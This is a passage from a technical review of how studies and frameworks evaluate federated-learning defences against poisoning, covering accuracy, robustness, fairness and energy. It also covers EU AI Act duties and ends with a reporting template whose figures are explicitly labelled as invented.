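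Poisoning can also waste energy when the model is meant to save it. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates mobile phone masts that learn together when to switch to sleep mode. The model poisoning attacks lowered the network's energy efficiency. They also lowered throughput, so part of the efficiency loss may come from worse service rather than higher energy consumption.

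## Reporting accuracy, robustness, fairness and energy together

An operator choosing a defence needs to know how accurate the model is, how well it resists attack, how well it serves its worst-off clients and how much energy the training uses. Published studies rarely report all four for the same system, although nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

### What the reviews counted

*A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Machine Learning* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, 2020) counted the metrics used in 231 studies from 2016 to January 2020. Measures of model performance appeared 257 times, communication cost 63 times, and computation cost, which included energy, 42 times. Attack success rate appeared six times, and there was no category for fairness. At most six studies therefore reported attack success rate alongside another metric, although some may have measured the effect of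 attacks as lost accuracy.

*A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checked what 55 prominent papers had measured. Only about 25% measured both communication and computation, the two parts of efficiency. The survey's tables have no columns for fairness or energy. The survey by Khan and colleagues comes closest to counting how many papers report these measures together. Only two of its 50 defence papers gave results for each client, so at most two could have shown how a defence affects both robustness and fairness across clients.

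Other reviews describe the gap without quantifying it. Aribe and Cagande, for example, write that few studies evaluate energy, fairness and privacy together, but they do not say how many of the 308 articles they reviewed do so. They use "robustness" to mean tolerance of heterogeneous data, so even a complete row in their comparison would include no results under attack.

Their comparison also shows that a joint table is of little use when its figures come from different experiments. They rate FedAvg best for energy, yet their table gives it 38 joules per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 for FedProx on handwriting and 36 for FedNova on MNIST. Multiplying by the number of rounds each method needed gives about 4,600 joules for FedAvg and 3,600 to 3,900 for the other two. Because the datasets differ, neither their rating nor these totals show reliably which method uses the least energy.

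### Why researchers leave measures out

The division between research communities has the best evidence. Chai and colleagues found that AI conference papers concentrate on accuracy and heterogeneous data, while tests with slow or disconnected devices appear mainly in systems papers. In their tables, none of the 21 AI conference papers is listed as including a poisoning experiment. This pattern arises partly because researchers send papers about attacks to security conferences, but it still means that reviewers in each field seldom see the other fields' measurements.

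Researchers define fairness and robustness in different ways. Taik and colleagues found four meanings of fairness, and "robustness" can refer to poisoning, adversarial examples, uneven data or lost connections. A paper can therefore report "robustness" without including an attacker, which makes joint reporting look more common than it is. The differing definitions probably don't stop anyone from measuring robustness.

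Some studies report no energy figures because they only ran simulations. Lo and colleagues found that 85% of studies evaluated their methods only by simulation. These studies couldn't measure the energy that real devices would use, but they could still have estimated it, which needs only the simulator's logs and a profile of each type of device.

Privacy rules explain even less, because a researcher running a simulation on public data has every client's results and can save them. In a deployed system, the server may not be allowed to see each client's accuracy, but it could still compute the variance from securely aggregated totals of the clients' accuracies $a_i$ and their squares $a_i^2$, and estimate worst-decile accuracy from the number of clients in each of ten accuracy bands.

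Publication incentives are a popular and plausible explanation, since a weak result on one metric gives reviewers a reason to reject a paper. This remains a conjecture, because none of these reviews compares accepted papers with rejected ones.

Chai and colleagues name workload as the major obstacle. They give no data, but a simple calculation supports their claim. Testing six defences on three data splits with five seeds takes 90 runs without attackers. Testing them against six attacks, each at three attacker shares, takes another 1,620. At one hour per run, the 1,710 runs would occupy one GPU for 71 days.

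Workload can explain why papers test few attacks, but not why they omit fairness and energy, which researchers can measure through better logging of the runs they are already doing. The attack tests can also be done with fewer runs. A tester could try all six attacks at one attacker share with two seeds, which takes 216 runs, and then run only the most damaging attack on each defence and split at all three shares with five new seeds, which takes 270. With the 90 attack-free runs, the total is 576, about a third of the full design. However, the most damaging attack at one share may not be the most damaging at another. ALIE, for example, can use larger perturbations when there are more attackers.

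### FedEval

Several groups have built tools for evaluating federated learning on many measures at once. Chai and colleagues developed FedEval, an open-source platform that runs each simulated client in its own container. FedEval collects the logs needed to estimate energy use by reading the traffic from each container's virtual network card and recording when each message leaves and arrives. It can therefore separate a client's computing time from its communication time.

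The platform's summary chart is less useful. FedEval's *Benchmarks* give each algorithm scores from 0 to 5. The robustness score covers uneven data, slow clients and clients that drop out. Scores for privacy and for security against poisoning depend only on what the server receives:

| What clients send | Privacy | Security against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0 | 5 |
| Readable updates from one local pass | 1 | 4 |
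| Readable updates from several local passes | 2 | 3 |
| Updates with privacy noise, or compressed | 3 | 2 |
| Updates under secure aggregation | 4 | 1 |
| Updates under homomorphic encryption | 5 | 0 |

The two scores always add up to 5, so the chart shows a perfect trade-off between privacy and security that was assumed rather than measured. Plain averaging, Multi-Krum and FLTrust would all get a 3 for security, because the server receives the same readable updates in each case. The developers call these scores temporary and plan to replace them as they run more attacks.

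The efficiency score has a more basic problem. A method that performs worse than the baseline gets

$$e^{\,1-P_b/P_a}$$

where $P_b$ is the baseline's time and $P_a$ the method's. A method that takes twice as long as the baseline scores 1.65, while the baseline itself scores 1 and a method that is 10% faster scores 1.4. The fraction is presumably upside down.

### Holistic Evaluation Metrics

*Holistic Evaluation Metrics* (Li, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) combines accuracy, the number of rounds and the time needed to reach 80% accuracy, and fairness across clients into one weighted average. Each measure has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, which depends on whether the clients are institutions, smartphones or other connected devices. The comparison includes no attackers or energy figures.

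The fairness component does not measure what its name suggests. It gives a higher score to a lower value of

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

where $a_i$ is client $i$'s accuracy. If every client has 50% accuracy, each contributes 0.35 to the sum. If half the clients have 100% and the other half 0%, every term is zero, and the model gets the best possible fairness score. A tester who borrows this framework should replace that component with the variance or worst-decile accuracy.

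### FederatedTrust and its carbon extension

*FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) averages scores for six "pillars": privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation, which covers how the system selects clients and combines their updates. The design includes poisoning defences, attack tests and a measure of the gap between demographic groups. The working prototype omits all three because the underlying software does not record which poisoning defence is in use, there are too many kinds of attack test, and measuring the group gap requires sensitive data.

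The prototype's robustness pillar instead averages scores for accuracy, personalisation, the number of clients and the smallest input change that would alter a prediction. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this last measure could replace attack tests, but it measures resistance to adversarial examples, not poisoning. In one experiment they defended against poisoning by combining client updates with a median instead of an average. They say this raised the federation pillar's score by 0.02, which adds about 0.003 to the overall score.

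The overall score can also hide large differences. Two set-ups both scored 0.56, although privacy was 0.31 in one and 0.64 in the other. These equal totals don't match the published pillar scores. The second set-up also scored higher on fairness and explainability, only 0.03 lower on robustness and the same on federation, so its total should be 0.10 higher unless its accountability score was 0.6 lower.

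Feng and colleagues added a seventh pillar for sustainability in 2025. The carbon intensity of the electricity counts for half of its score, the efficiency of the chips for a quarter and the size of the job for a quarter. A job with 1,000 clients and 1,000 rounds in Switzerland scored 0.55, slightly better than the 0.53 for a job with eight clients and ten rounds in South Africa.

The ranking is badly wrong if the aim is to limit emissions. The settings given imply that the Swiss clients complete 72 million local training rounds in total, while the South African clients complete just 24. Swiss electricity is only 22 times cleaner, so the Swiss job would emit more than 100,000 times as much carbon, even ignoring its larger model and less efficient chips. The score doesn't reflect this because it averages energy use and carbon intensity instead of multiplying them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge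 that they had no measured emissions to check the scores against and that the weights need refinement.

### What the frameworks cover

The MarsFL benchmark by Huang and colleagues comes closest to what someone testing defences needs. It covers untargeted attacks, backdoors, fairness and accuracy on heterogeneous data, but not energy. None of the 21 earlier surveys that they list had covered all four of the subjects in MarsFL.

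| Framework | Poisoning | Fairness | Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedEval | Score based on the protocol, without an attack | No | Traffic and time only | Chart with several scores |
| Holistic Evaluation Metrics | No | Flawed formula | Time only | One score |
| FederatedTrust prototype | No attack tests | Participation, accuracy and class balance | No | One score and six pillars |
| Carbon extension | No attack tests | The same | Score based on location, chips and job size | One score and seven pillars |
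| MarsFL | Yes | Performance and rewards | No | Separate measures |

No framework in the table combines real poisoning tests with an energy figure.

### One score or several

The case for a single score is that an operator eventually has to choose one system. Someone who compares ten columns will weight them anyway, and a formula at least makes the weights public. A score can also reveal a good compromise. Li and colleagues point to FedAvg combined with ProtoNet, a personalisation method, which they rank first for connected devices although it is best on no single measure. (Their printed weights and values actually put another combination slightly ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69.)

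The main objection is that the weights can decide the winner. This table uses Li and colleagues' own component values and weights to compare FedAvg with FedDyn, an algorithm for heterogeneous data, combined with ProtoNet. The last two columns recalculate the scores:

| | Accuracy | Convergence | Computing efficiency | Fairness | Institutions | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for institutions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | | |
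| Weights for smartphones | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | | |
| FedAvg | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.00 | **0.79** | 0.61 |
| FedDyn with ProtoNet | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.66 | **0.78** |

The two algorithms are the same in the last two columns. If the other three measures each have a weight of 1, FedAvg ranks first when fairness has a weight above about 1.5. Few operators could say confidently whether fairness matters 1.4 or 1.6 times as much as convergence, and the fairness values here come from the flawed formula.

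Equal weights do not give measures equal influence either. For institutions, accuracy and fairness both have a weight of 3. But accuracy varies only from 0.84 to 0.89 across the nine algorithms tested, so it can move the final score by 0.02. Li and colleagues rescaled fairness to span the full range from 0 to 1, so it can move the score by 0.38. Rescaling also makes each score depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison.

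Some rankings hold even when the weights change. Feng and colleagues compare two hypothetical projects, one in Johannesburg and one in Zurich. Zurich has the higher overall score, 0.65 to 0.53, and does much better on fairness and sustainability. Johannesburg leads by 0.06 on privacy and 0.03 on robustness. Even if sustainability had zero weight, privacy would need about seven times the weight of fairness to put Johannesburg ahead. Anyone who publishes a single score should also report how much the weights would have to change to reverse the ranking.

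More seriously, averaging lets a good result on one measure offset a dangerous result on another. A diagnostic model trained on clean electricity could get a good average score despite having a backdoor that makes it unacceptable to use. Operators can address this by setting limits, such as rejecting any defence that lets a backdoor succeed more than 10% of the time.

Combining measures is sound when they share a unit. Chai and colleagues observe that nobody can say whether a 10% saving in communication is better than a 15% saving in computation, and suggest energy and carbon as common measures. Evaluators can convert both savings to joules and add them. Accuracy, vulnerability to backdoors and fairness have no common unit, so a table of separate measures is the better default. An operator who can defend the weights can add a weighted score.

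### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no figures or relative weights for them. Providers' instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

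The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, whereas in federated learning the term usually means forging a client's update. A forged update doesn't fit neatly into either of the Act's two poisoning categories. But the Act's list is not exhaustive, so a provider would be unwise to assume that forged updates are exempt.

Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. The duty to document energy consumption applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, so the provider of a high-risk system trained by federated learning can comply without reporting its energy use.

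The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A phone keyboard would normally fall outside both groups.

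### A reporting template

One table can report accuracy, robustness, fairness and energy together if the text above it states the threat model, the dataset and its split, the number of seeds, the attacks tried and the devices used for the energy estimate. **All the figures below are invented.** They describe a system with 100 clients per round, 10% of them malicious, and are averages over five seeds. Energy and traffic are the totals needed to reach 80% accuracy without an attack.

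| Measure | Better | Plain average | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | Higher | 86% | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Accuracy, most damaging attack | Higher | 41% | 74% | 68% | 70% |
| Backdoor success rate | Lower | 88% | 22% | 9% | 30% |
| Worst-decile accuracy, no attack | Higher | 71% | 66% | 58% | 61% |
| Worst-decile accuracy, most damaging attack | Higher | 20% | 52% | 37% | 45% |
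| Energy, clients and network | Lower | 7.4 kWh | 8.1 kWh | 8.9 kWh | 9.6 kWh |
| Data transferred | Lower | 4.0 TB | 4.4 TB | 4.8 TB | 5.2 TB |

An option can be ruled out if another beats it on every measure in the table. Defence A beats defence C in all seven rows, so no positive weighting of the measures could justify choosing C over A. If accuracy varied by a point between seeds, A's one-point lead without an attack might be due to chance, but C would still have no measured advantage over A.

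The other three options remain. Plain averaging is the most accurate and uses the least energy when there is no attack, B is best against backdoors, and A is best against untargeted attacks. An operator can choose among them by setting limits. A group of hospitals that requires at least 50% accuracy for its worst-served tenth during an attack has to choose A. A bank that will not accept a backdoor success rate above 10% has to choose B, but should then consider the 58% in the fourth row, because B would reduce accuracy for its worst-served clients even without an attack.

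This way of reading works only if the table stays short. If two defences were equally good and their results varied independently across measures, one would beat the other on both measures in a two-measure table half the time, but on all seven in a seven-measure table less than 2% of the time. With twenty measures, the comparison would rule out almost no options. Extra measures, such as server energy or the share of honest updates rejected, belong in a second table unless they could change the operator's decision.
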